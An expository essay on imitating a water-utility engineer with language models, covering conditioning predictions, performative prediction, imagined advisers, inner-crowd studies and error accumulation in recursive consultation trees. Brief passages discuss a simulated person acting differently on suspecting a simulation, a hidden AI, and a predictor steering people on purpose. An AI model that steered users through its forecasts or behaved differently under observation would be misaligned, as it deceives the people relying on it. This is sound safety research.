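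The imitated people might also suspect that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine using a simulated interview with Bill Gates to run a company. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions what his answers were for, conclude that he was in a simulation, and start behaving differently. A copy of Dana whose toxicologist always answers instantly has a similar reason to be suspicious.

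### Ways to keep the author human

The least ambitious remedy is to ask the AI for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing requests from most to least plausible, trying them in that order, and stopping when the answers stop improving, because a less plausible request would then add danger without adding ability. This works only up to the level of what some conceivable group of people could do, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think any wording of the request is safe above that level.

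Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model learns never to predict it. But any AI text left in the data is evidence against that rule, and the available detectors miss some. In Veselovsky and colleagues' test, a popular detector recognised only six of ten summaries by ChatGPT. Filters also can't remove an AI's influence on what people write themselves. If Omar gets his opinion from a chatbot and writes it to Dana in his own words, every detector will classify his message as human.

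Labels seem more promising for a utility. Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling each training text with its date and source, and never labeling one falsely, so that operators can later ask for a text with a particular label. A utility could add which tools Dana had open when she made each entry. The model might still treat some labels as possibly wrong, but a single employer can check its own records far better than a company can check text collected from the whole internet.

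Hubinger and colleagues also discuss predicting the past, which resembles imitating Dana as she was in 2022. If developers train only on old data, they lose all the later data. If they train on all of it and then describe an invented past, the model may detect the contradiction. For example, a model told that it is March 2021 and that a monitor first sold in 2025 has raised an alarm could reasonably infer that the text is fiction.

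Their more exotic suggestion is to describe a future with fewer AIs. The operators might tell the model that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even that there has been a nuclear war, and that the surviving safety researchers are still working. But no story about the future lowers the chance that a hidden AI already exists. In the example above, that chance stays at 1 in 10,000, so any request less likely than that remains dangerous. The operators could instead describe a world whose AIs are trustworthy, but they would need to know how people had made them so, and if they knew that, they could build a trustworthy AI themselves and wouldn't need the prediction.

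### When the prediction changes Dana

Even a perfectly labelled file can mislead if Dana sees the imitator's predictions before she decides. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that forecasting the economy was impossible, because an influential forecast changes what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the study of this effect in machine learning, which Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts, like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run. A forecast of light traffic on a road can turn out wrong because drivers who see it switch to that road.

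Suppose that Dana, without advice, closes the intake on 30 out of 100 readings of a certain ambiguous kind. The utility gives her a screen that shows the action the imitator predicts she is more likely to take, which for these readings is to keep the intake open. She follows the screen half the time and otherwise decides as before, so she now closes the intake on only 15 out of 100.

The imitator always predicts "keep it open". That was wrong for 30% of her old decisions but is wrong for only 15% of the new ones. Its error has halved, although it has learned nothing about Dana. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a newly deployed model into two parts, which here are

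$$\underbrace{15\%}_{\text{error in use}} = \underbrace{30\%}_{\text{error on the old data}} + \underbrace{(15\% - 30\%)}_{\text{effect of using it}}$$

They call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second part "steering". All of the improvement here is steering, but someone who looked only at the accuracy figures would think the imitator had come to understand her better.

Retraining doesn't help, because the imitator now estimates that she closes the intake 15% of the time and shows her the same advice, and she again closes it 15% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it best fits the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since the data never contradict the model's predictions.

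If the first training data had instead come from an unusual month in which Dana closed the intake 60% of the time, the screen would show "close it". She would follow that advice half the time and close the intake on 30% of the remaining readings, so she would close it on 65 readings out of 100. This rate is also stable. Neither record shows the 30% rate at which Dana closes the intake on her own.

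Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a suitable measure of error, repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes. Dana's screen fails that condition because a move from 49% to 51% reverses the advice. Showing her the percentage might make her response more gradual.

Comparing the forecasts with what happens next isn't enough to reveal the problem. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it gives a 15% chance happen 15% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass a much stricter version of this test on outcomes it influences and still have the largest possible error.

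To stop a predictor from steering people on purpose, Hubinger and colleagues propose committing to ignore its output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then asking it to predict only what happens in those cases. Their main doubt is that people may still read similar forecasts from other predictors.

The utility could try this on a small scale by hiding the screen for one ambiguous reading in twenty. After 1,000 such readings, it would have 50 decisions that Dana made without the screen. If she still closes the intake 30% of the time on her own, she would close it about 15 times, compared with the seven or eight expected from the assisted record. She would also have to avoid consulting her chatbot on those readings, or her decisions would reflect its advice instead.

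### Records made without AI

To find out how much of the imitated Dana's behavior comes from a chatbot, the utility needs to know which decisions the real Dana made without one. Sehgal and colleagues have shown how to do this by matching chat histories to finished work. An employer could do the same with the chats on its own computers, but it would miss anything Dana asked on her phone.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. The utility could run drills in which a coin toss decides whether Dana may use AI, train one imitator on the drills with AI and another on those without, and test both on new readings. If their predictions agree, it hardly matters whether the utility imitates Dana with AI or without it. If they differ, the utility can see which decisions the chatbot changes, and can ask Dana and her manager whether they want the imitator to make those decisions with the chatbot's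 help. Omar and Ines would have to follow the same rule during the drills, because otherwise they could pass an AI's advice to Dana by phone.

The drills can't return Dana to how she was before she used an AI. She can go a night without the chatbot, but she will still remember what she has learned from it since 2022. Xu and Malkin cite research which found that people now use words that chatbots favour, such as "delve", more often. Veselovsky and colleagues could rely on their 128 human summaries because people had written them before ChatGPT came out, and nobody can collect more summaries written under those conditions.

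## What an imagined adviser can add

A chatbot's replies can contain facts that Dana doesn't know, but an imitator that makes up Omar's side of a phone call can draw only on what it already has. The made-up advice can still help, because people often make progress by imagining what a colleague would say, and some AI systems solve more problems when they argue with themselves. How much an imagined adviser helps depends on whether Dana needs knowledge that nobody in the conversation has or just needs someone to think harder about the information already available.

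### The limit on made-up advice

Suppose Omar has read an unpublished report on the compound, and nothing in the model's training or in Dana's question reflects it. An imagined Omar could pass on its findings only by luck. The general rule is a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. Let $O$ be what Omar knows, let $C$ be everything the imitator has to go on (the trained model and Dana's question), and let $A$ be the advice it writes in Omar's name. Since it writes $A$ from $C$ alone,

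$$I(O;A) \le I(O;C).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality still holds if the imitator writes with some randomness, as long as that randomness is independent of Omar. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) explains a related theorem about computer programs with the remark, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

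*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves that the best decision based on $C$ is always at least as good as the best decision based on the advice alone. The proof is that anyone who has $C$ could write the advice themselves and then do whatever a reader of the advice would have done.

Suppose Omar knows whether tonight's level of the compound is dangerous, and that yes and no are equally likely before anyone asks him. His real answer gives one bit of information. If the model's training points to the right answer 80% of the time, $C$ contains about 0.28 bits. Now suppose the imagined Omar gives the opposite of the model's best answer one time in ten, because the imitator writes with some randomness. He then agrees with the real Omar 74% of the time, and his advice gives about 0.17 bits. The imitator could bring agreement back to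 nearly 80% by imagining a hundred Omars and taking a majority vote, but imagining more of them could not raise it above 80%.

The imitator can get past this limit by looking something up. If the imagined Omar can search a toxicology database, his advice can include information from it that wasn't in the model.

### Toxicology that Dana wouldn't use

The inequality compares the advice with the whole model rather than with Dana. A faithful imitation of Dana must leave out any toxicology she doesn't know, even if it is in the model, but the imitator can use it when writing Omar's reply. The imitated Dana may then learn something from the call, even though the call adds no information to the model as a whole.

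The model may draw on different knowledge depending on how the designers ask. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on June 16, the model should answer as an astronomer would, and so miss the cycle. If it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it is predicting an observation, and its answer may reflect the cycle. By the same reasoning, the imitator might produce better toxicology by completing a laboratory report than by completing Omar's half of a phone call.

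Cunningham also shows mathematically how a model that imitates two people can answer a question that neither of them can. In a version with Dana and Omar, a contaminant's danger score is the sum of a base level, an effect from the speed of the water, and an effect from whether the plant has added chlorine. Each effect can raise or lower the score.

| Flow | Chlorine | Danger score | Who has seen this case |
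|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 15 | Both |
| Fast | No | 9 | Dana |
| Slow | Yes | 11 | Omar |
| Fast | Yes | ? | Nobody |

Dana can work out that fast water takes 6 off the score, but she doesn't know what chlorine does. Omar can work out that chlorine takes off 4, but he doesn't know what fast water does. In Cunningham's model, people divide whatever they can't explain evenly among the possible causes, so Dana guesses −3 for the last case and Omar guesses −2. An imitator that has learned from both sets of records can subtract both effects from 15 and get the right answer, 5.

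The model could also reach 5 by simulating a phone call. The imitated Dana would guess −3 on her own, but she can work out the answer once the imagined Omar mentions that chlorine takes off 4. The call combines two facts that a prediction of either person alone would have kept separate. It adds no information to the model, since the answer already followed from its training data.

This works only if people mostly write about what they have seen. Cunningham conjectures that if Dana and Omar had each written down a guess for every possible case, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. It would give the case with fast water and no chlorine a score of 5.5, although Dana has seen that the score is 9. A file in which Dana often speculates about toxicology could therefore make the imagined Omar's advice worse.

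The model might also contain knowledge that Dana can't put into words. She may see at a glance that a trace looks wrong without being able to explain why, and a model that predicts her reactions accurately must contain some of that skill. The imitator could show the imitated Dana a thousand slightly altered versions of tonight's trace and find out which change makes her stop worrying, which would give the real Dana a specific question to investigate instead of a hunch. In 2023, Cunningham found little clear evidence that imitation alone had beaten the best people at anything, partly because most tests treated people's answers as correct by definition.

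### Working out what follows

The data-processing inequality ignores effort, so a fact counts as already present if it follows from the data, even if working it out would take a century. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this makes standard information theory a poor guide to what real reasoners can learn. Their best example is the superhuman chess program AlphaZero, which saw no human games. The rules and the training program are both short, so by the usual measures AlphaZero has learned almost nothing. The paper proposes measuring epiplexity, roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data. Unlike the usual measures, epiplexity can increase through computation alone.

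The utility's file has many facts of this kind. Suppose it holds a map of the pipes and tonight's pumping rates, which together imply that the contaminated water will reach the hospital at 4:10. The arrival time isn't new information in the inequality's sense, but Dana can't act on it until somebody calculates it. An imagined colleague who asks "How long have we got?" could prompt that calculation and change her decision without knowing anything she doesn't.

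But an imitator could do that sum without imagining a colleague, so a fair test has to compare imaginary advisers with the same amount of ordinary thinking. Tran and Kiela ran such a test on questions that require combining several facts. They gave a single AI a fixed budget of thinking tokens and gave each team of AIs the same total budget to share. In one team, two members tried to answer, a third extracted the key facts and a fourth looked for pitfalls. In another, two AIs answered separately and criticised each other.

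With 500 thinking tokens, the single AI got 39.0% right on average across four models and two sets of questions. The debaters got 38.0%, and the team with four roles got 36.5%. The teams did better with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say the models did hardly any useful reasoning with so few. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single AI was the best or statistically tied with the best. The models are old, and the budget didn't reliably control how much thinking the Gemini models in the test did, so the small differences don't mean much. Still, splitting the work among several advisers gave no clear benefit beyond that of the extra thinking.

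*PACE* (2026) points out that the argument for this result holds only if the total budget stays the same and the single AI reasons just as well when it has more text to deal with. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) likewise finds that the case for a single AI weakens if the AI's accuracy depends on how much it has to read. Dana's imitator might well have that problem, since it has ten years of readings to go through. A fresh copy that sees only the last hour of data could notice something the first run overlooked, even though the first run had that data too.

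### Asking yourself twice

People can also get a second opinion from themselves. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger for people who guessed again three weeks later. According to FORRT's *Measuring the Crowd Within*, part of a catalogue of repeated studies, a 2014 replication found that averaging helped whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later, but it didn't confirm that waiting increased the benefit.

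Averaging works because errors can cancel. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. If the guesses are 110 and 120, averaging is no better on average than picking one at random. A second guess is most useful when it errs in the opposite direction from the first, but people who repeat a guess tend to make the same mistake again.

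In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to get more varied guesses out of one person. They asked 101 students for the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Some students just guessed again. The others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and give another answer.

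| What people averaged with their first guess | Reduction in error | How often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated guess | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| A guess made after arguing against the first | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| Another person's guess | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

Arguing with yourself therefore improved accuracy a little over half as much as asking somebody else did. But it made about a quarter of the people who tried it less accurate.

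A much larger set of guesses came from a Dutch casino chain, which invited visitors to estimate how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass. The closest guess won €100,000, and people could enter more than once. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from three years of the competition. Averaging ten guesses from one person was slightly less accurate than averaging one guess from each of two people. Even averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

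Their explanation divides the error in a guess into a bias $\mu$ that everybody shares, a personal bias with variance $\tau^2$, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, which changes from guess to guess. The expected squared error from averaging $t$ guesses by one person, and from averaging one guess by each of $T$ people, is

$$\underbrace{\mu^2 + \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{t}}_{\text{one person}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\mu^2 + \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{T}}_{T\text{ people}}.$$

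More guesses from one person remove the noise but leave the personal bias. Setting the two errors equal and letting $t$ grow without limit gives

$$T = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

People's individual guesses improved as they went along, apart from any benefit of averaging. After allowing for this, van Dolder and van den Assem found that the personal bias had about twice the variance of the noise. At that ratio, the average of endless guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of single guesses from one and a half people.

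In these competitions, averaging two guesses made at the same moment reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, and averaging guesses made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. People chose their own timing, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that even with unlimited time between guesses, averaging one person's guesses would be slightly less accurate than averaging two people's.

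This makes many copies of Dana look like a poor substitute for Omar. A fresh copy has no memory of the first copy's guess, so perhaps the copies' guesses are more like guesses Dana makes weeks apart than guesses she makes together. A thousand copies would still share her personal bias, and if the casino figures apply here, their average would be about as accurate as the average of two people's guesses. But the comparison applies to quick estimates. Copies that each check a different part of the log gather information, which is more useful than guessing again.

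### Imagining someone who disagrees

In another series of studies, participants did something closer to what the imitator does when it writes Omar's lines. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to guess a quantity, then guess again as someone they often disagree with would. Across five experiments with 6,425 people, averaging these two guesses improved accuracy more than averaging two ordinary guesses. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, imagining a friend who usually agrees with you was no better than guessing again.

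The method went wrong when the true answer was near the end of a scale. About 95% of American adults owned a mobile phone, so an estimate could be much too low but only slightly too high, and people who imagined a contrary friend changed their estimates too much. Dana could make this mistake if the true risk tonight is close to zero, because an imaginary Omar who disagrees with her would almost have to give a higher estimate.

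*Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* later reanalysed the data behind the main result and concluded that the benefit was an illusion, because the original analysis hadn't allowed for the method working better on some questions than on others. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* offered a way to reconcile the findings. In its three new experiments with 2,884 people, imagining disagreement helped on hard questions and did harm on easy ones, which makes sense because someone who is already nearly right has little to gain from a very different opinion.

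*From inner diversity to outer crowds* looks at the second guesses themselves, averaged over many people. Imagining someone who disagrees made those guesses more varied, but the crowd's average was no more accurate overall, because it got better on some questions and worse on others. Arguing against one's first answer, which had helped individual students in Herzog and Hertwig's study, made the crowd's average worse. So imagining an opponent reliably changes a person's answer, but the change is useful only if the person has relevant knowledge that the first answer left out.

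### The voices in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models now do something that looks like this without anyone telling them to. They write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the chain often includes remarks like "Wait, that can't be right". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Another AI read each chain and recorded whether it contained behaviour typical of a conversation.

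DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, to ask a question and then answer it. It was also about 21 points more likely to switch points of view and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. These figures account for reasoning models writing more. The behaviours were more common on harder problems. In a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 raised objections to its own steps, while DeepSeek-V3 reached a wrong answer without questioning its steps.

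That comparison doesn't show that the conversation caused the better answers, so Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model. They found a pattern of activity that tends to appear with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game about combining numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

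Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results far more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the improvement didn't come through checking and similar habits, but that estimate relies on a statistical model of how the behaviours affect one another. A simpler explanation is that "Oh!" often comes just before someone notices a mistake, and that the improvement comes from noticing mistakes. If so, a single voice that kept checking its work might help a model about as much.

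The researchers also trained a small model on Countdown by reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for using the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% over 250 steps. The model began to question itself and express conflicting views more often, although nobody had rewarded it for this. By step 120 it was writing "we", and the AI that read its reasoning identified two characters, one methodical and one more experimental.

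In another experiment, a model first learned from examples of several characters solving problems together. During reinforcement learning, it then improved faster than a model that had first learned from one voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the other. With a different small model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. This is the paper's best evidence that conversation itself is useful, because both sets of examples contained correct solutions to the same problems. But the models were tiny by today's standards, and the original model, trained on neither set, eventually caught up with the one trained on conversations.

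These voices, which don't represent particular people, appeared because training rewarded accuracy and so favoured whatever kind of argument leads to right answers. The imagined Omar appears because the imitator predicts that Dana would phone him, and its training favours whatever he would normally say in her log, which could be "Sounds fine to me". A designer who wants the benefit that Kim and colleagues found would have to reward the imagined conversations for leading to good decisions, and the system would then no longer be a pure imitator of Dana.

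### "You are an expert toxicologist"

The quickest way to create an imagined expert is to tell a chatbot that it is one. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general and specialist knowledge. Every version of the instruction lowered the model's score in all four subject areas compared with using no persona. The shortest version did the least damage, with a score of 68.0%. The scores may have fallen because following the instruction takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to recall facts.

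Personas worked better on MT-Bench, where the model writes longer answers and gets a score out of ten. Detailed expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including extracting information from a text (by 0.65) and science and engineering (by 0.60). They lowered scores in coding by 0.65, the humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10. So a persona may help a model organise an answer as an expert would, but it doesn't seem to improve the model's recall.

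This fits Cunningham's account, in which a toxicology question already leads the model to answer like a toxicologist, so the label adds nothing. A persona based on the real Omar's file could add his opinions and his knowledge of the plant. But for facts about the compound, the utility would probably do better to ask the model directly, without naming Omar.

### What this means for Dana's three calls

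The engineer at the next desk is the easiest to replace, because a copy of Dana can check her reasoning if it has the log. The copy should form its own view before it sees hers, because people tend to stick close to a number they have already seen. Imagining someone who disagrees also seems to help with hard questions like tonight's reading. But the real engineer might catch a mistake that Dana always makes, which a copy won't do.

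Whether the imitator can replace Omar depends on what he would have contributed. If the compound is well known, the model may have learned his answer from thousands of documents. If he would have relied on something he heard last week, the model has no access to it. The imagined Omar may sound equally sure in both cases. Asking him several times could reveal that his answers vary, which would be a warning, but consistent answers might still be wrong. The utility could test the model beforehand on questions that the real Omar has answered privately and check how often it gives the same answers.

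Only the real manager can give permission, but an imagined one can still raise objections, for instance by asking who has warned the hospital. Dana can deal with those objections before she rings.

Imagined advisers can also help the imitator decide which real people to wake. The imitator can work through what Dana would do after each answer that Omar might plausibly give. If Dana's decision would depend only on how much of the compound an infant can safely drink in six hours, the imitator can wake Omar and ask him that, instead of reading him the whole log. If Dana would close the intake whatever Omar said, the imitator can phone the manager without waking him.

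## Whether deeper trees give better or worse answers

An imitator that simulates one phone call has only a few chances to go wrong. A consultation tree can contain hundreds or billions of imitated people, most of whom build on what others have told them. The people in a bigger tree can examine more of the problem, but they also make more mistakes, and one of those mistakes may reach the final answer.

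### How errors add up

Suppose Dana asks three copies of herself about tonight's reading, each copy asks three more, and so on for five levels below her. Counting Dana, the tree has

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364$$

people. Suppose that each of them gets their own step wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that any mistake spoils the final answer. The answer is then right with probability

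$$0.99^{364} \approx 0.026.$$

So a tree of people who are each 99% reliable would be right about 2.6% of the time.

Voting makes the tree much more reliable. If three copies attempt each step separately and the majority wins, a step fails only when at least two of them err, which has a probability of about 0.0003. The whole tree is then right about 90% of the time, or 99.6% with five copies at each step.

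In that calculation, the three copies at each place share one set of replies from the level below, so they have to ask the same questions. Each copy could instead ask its own questions, with three fresh copies answering each one. That takes 199,290 copies rather than 1,092, but a mistake near the bottom can then be outvoted at every level above it. With a 1% error rate, the final answer is wrong about 0.04% of the time, and adding more levels hardly changes that.

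This protection fails if the copies are too unreliable. Let $p$ be the chance that a copy makes a mistake of her own, $e$ the chance that her answer is wrong for any reason, and $q$ the chance that a vote of three is wrong. If one wrong reply is enough to mislead her, then

$$e = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)^3, \qquad q = 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

The error rate can settle at a low value only if $p$ is below about 3%. When $p$ is 4%, the top answer is wrong 5% of the time with seven levels below it and 43% of the time with ten.

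All of this assumes that copies err independently, which copies of one person probably won't. Suppose part of the 1% comes from blind spots every copy has, and the rest from lapses that affect copies at random. The results below are for the tree of 364 places, with three votes at each place and shared replies.

| Share of errors that all copies have in common | Chance that the final answer is right |
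|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A tenth | 64% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 2.6% |

Even when only a tenth of the errors are shared, no number of voters can raise the figure above 69%.

In the casino guesses described earlier, a person's lasting bias had about twice the variance of the noise that averaging removes. Those guesses were quick estimates of a quantity, so the figure can't be converted into a row of the table, but it suggests that copies of Dana would share much of their error.

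In another respect, the arithmetic overstates the risk of a bad answer, because many mistakes don't affect the final answer. If Dana would close the intake whatever her copies told her about the mains pressure, a wrong figure does no harm. She might also notice that a reply is impossible, for instance if it has water flowing uphill.

### What depth could do if nobody made a mistake

In theory, deep trees look much better. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a language model that can pause, give a smaller question to a fresh copy of itself, and continue when the answer comes back. The copy starts with only its question, and its working disappears once it has replied, so no copy has to read very much, however large the whole job is.

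Suppose each copy can hold at most $S$ symbols at a time, counting the original problem. Yang and colleagues prove how much various arrangements of copies could do under this limit.

| Arrangement | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| One copy that writes out all its reasoning | At most, problems that take roughly $S^2$ steps |
| One copy that summarises its notes to free up space, or a tree with a fixed number of levels | Problems that need about $S$ symbols of memory |
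| A tree of any depth | Problems that take up to $2^{O(S)}$ steps |

If $S$ grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, the last row covers EXP, the class that weak HCH reached in the proof described earlier. That proof assumed a person who could solve any problem in P, while this one uses a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, at every place in the tree.

Deep trees gain this power because each question can cover just one detail. Suppose Dana wants to know what a calculation had written in a certain place after a million steps. She can ask copies what was in that place and the places on either side one step earlier, and then apply the calculation's rule. Each question only has to name a step and a place, and 20 binary digits are enough for a number up to a million.

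But the tree becomes enormous. If every copy asks three questions about the previous step, tracing a calculation back 50 steps puts about $7 \times 10^{23}$ copies on the lowest level, although the tree contains only 2,601 different questions. A shared list of answers would avoid most of the repetition, but the basic model has no such list. The tree may also need about as many levels as the calculation has steps.

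The proof assumes that every copy applies the rule correctly every time. If a calculation has a million steps and any mistake ruins it, a 90% chance of success requires an error rate of about one in ten million per step, even without any repeated questions. Yang and colleagues accept that mistakes could spread as trees get deeper. They reply that a single model writing out equally long reasoning runs the same risk, and that in a tree one copy's muddled reasoning can't confuse the other copies because they don't see it.

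They also trained models to work this way. One task was to decide whether a set of statements could each be made true or false so that a list of conditions was satisfied. A copy guesses whether one statement is true and gives the rest of the puzzle to a new copy. If that fails, it tries the opposite guess. Qwen2.5-3B, a fairly small model, was trained on puzzles with up to 30 conditions. It got 98% of the easy puzzles right and 95% of the medium ones, but only 64% of the hard ones, which had 31 to 50 conditions. A coin toss would get 50%, and the best of the larger models without special training got 53%. So the method carried over to larger searches but became much less reliable.

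The other task was to decide who could force a win from a position on a four-by-four Go board. This works much like Dana's chess method. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a model that wrote everything into one text. The recursive model never had to read more than 54 tokens at a time, while the other model had to read up to 16,356.

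On searches of ordinary length, the recursive model reproduced the entire search for 91.8% of positions but gave the right winner for 99.2%. With only two possible answers, a flawed search often ends at the right one. This is some evidence against the assumption that any error makes the final answer wrong, though someone who relied on the search to explain the answer would sometimes get a bad explanation.

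### Errors in the original training loop

The first experiments on amplification used five toy tasks. In one, Christiano and colleagues gave a model a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asked where a certain item would end up after many shuffles. To answer a question about 63 shuffles, a short program standing in for the person asked the model where the item would be after 31. It then asked where an item starting there would be after another 31, and looked up the last shuffle itself. As in the loop described earlier, the model learned to give the final answer directly, starting with questions about only a few shuffles.

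This worked almost as well as training the model on the correct answers, although it took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. It required 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

Accuracy dropped slightly at each further level of questions, because an answer at one level relied on several answers from the level below. Training may have helped keep the drop small. If the answers that the model learns from are wrong at random 1% of the time, a model that always gives its most likely answer can still learn the right one. But if the answers to a certain kind of question are always wrong in the same way, the model will learn the mistake. The program also answered with a question mark when the replies it received contradicted each other, which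 stopped some bad answers from being treated as good ones.

In one of the tasks, finding a route through a network, the program even asked the model the same question the program was trying to answer. It requested a first step along the route, got another candidate by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and kept the better of the two. Unlike the people in Vaniver's infinite tower, the program added a comparison in each round, so the model's suggestions could improve.

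The toy tasks had few levels, and a distilled model might have trouble with more. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, He (2026) trained GPT-2, a small, very old model, to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions without writing out its reasoning. On expressions beyond those in its training, accuracy correlated at −0.92 with the number of nested levels and only −0.21 with length. At seven levels, accuracy was close to chance. Increasing the model's layers from four to eight changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. He argues that each layer can work out only one level of nesting. Models that write out their reasoning can take many more steps than they have layers, so the problem mainly affects a distilled model that has to answer immediately.

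### People who each saw one part

Other trials used real people instead of a program. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists one in which people worked on programming puzzles in a relay. In a similar relay with mathematics problems, each person had ten minutes before somebody else took over. The groups struggled, but *Solving Math Problems by Relay* notes that the cause might have been the problems, the teams or the software, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the idea can work.

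Ought (2020) learned more from a trial with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported this claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. Another expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument, such as one small claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be right. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

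| What the judges had | Accuracy | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The main claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 69% | 42% |

Accuracy rose with depth, but the evidence for this is weak. Ought set the pass marks after seeing the results and chose different ones for each depth. With other settings, accuracy in the deepest version fell as low as 55%. The last two rows differ by about two reviews out of 49, and Ought doesn't claim the difference is real.

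When every step must pass, longer arguments are more likely to be rejected, even if they are sound. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, a true claim that needs four steps is approved only about two-thirds of the time. Ought accepted this because it mostly wanted to avoid approving false claims, and the deepest version approved just one.

The mistakes that judges shared are more worrying for a tree of copies. Ought also tried requiring roughly three-quarters of the judges to think each step more likely right than wrong. Nine of the 25 false claims still passed, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The smaller claims established that the reviewer had discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading.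 But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Different people, judging separately, missed this gap, and copies of one of them would presumably miss it too.

Splitting the reviews also hid useful context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, one of whom had finished college. But the evidence was scattered through the review, so the second expert couldn't find a short quotation that disproved the claim.

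Deep trees of people are hard to organise. Beth Barnes, who had studied how people behave in a related scheme called debate, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that a tree with 30 places needs 30 different people, because nobody is supposed to know more than their own part. In debate, two AIs argue over an answer in front of a judge. One effectively has a whole tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other leads the judge down to the claim that looks weakest. A path down the tree of 364 people includes only six of them, so the judge has very little to check. But this works only if the second AI can find the flaw and has a reason to point it out.

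### Models that call themselves

Most of the recent evidence comes from trees of AI models, which are much easier to run. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model work on texts that were too long for it to read. A program holds the text and gives the model only the text's length and opening. The model then writes code that cuts out passages and sends them to other models with questions. At depth 1, those other models only answer the questions. At depth 2 or 3, they can also write code and call further models. In the main tests, GPT-5 was the top model and a smaller version of it answered the calls.

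| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large collections of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

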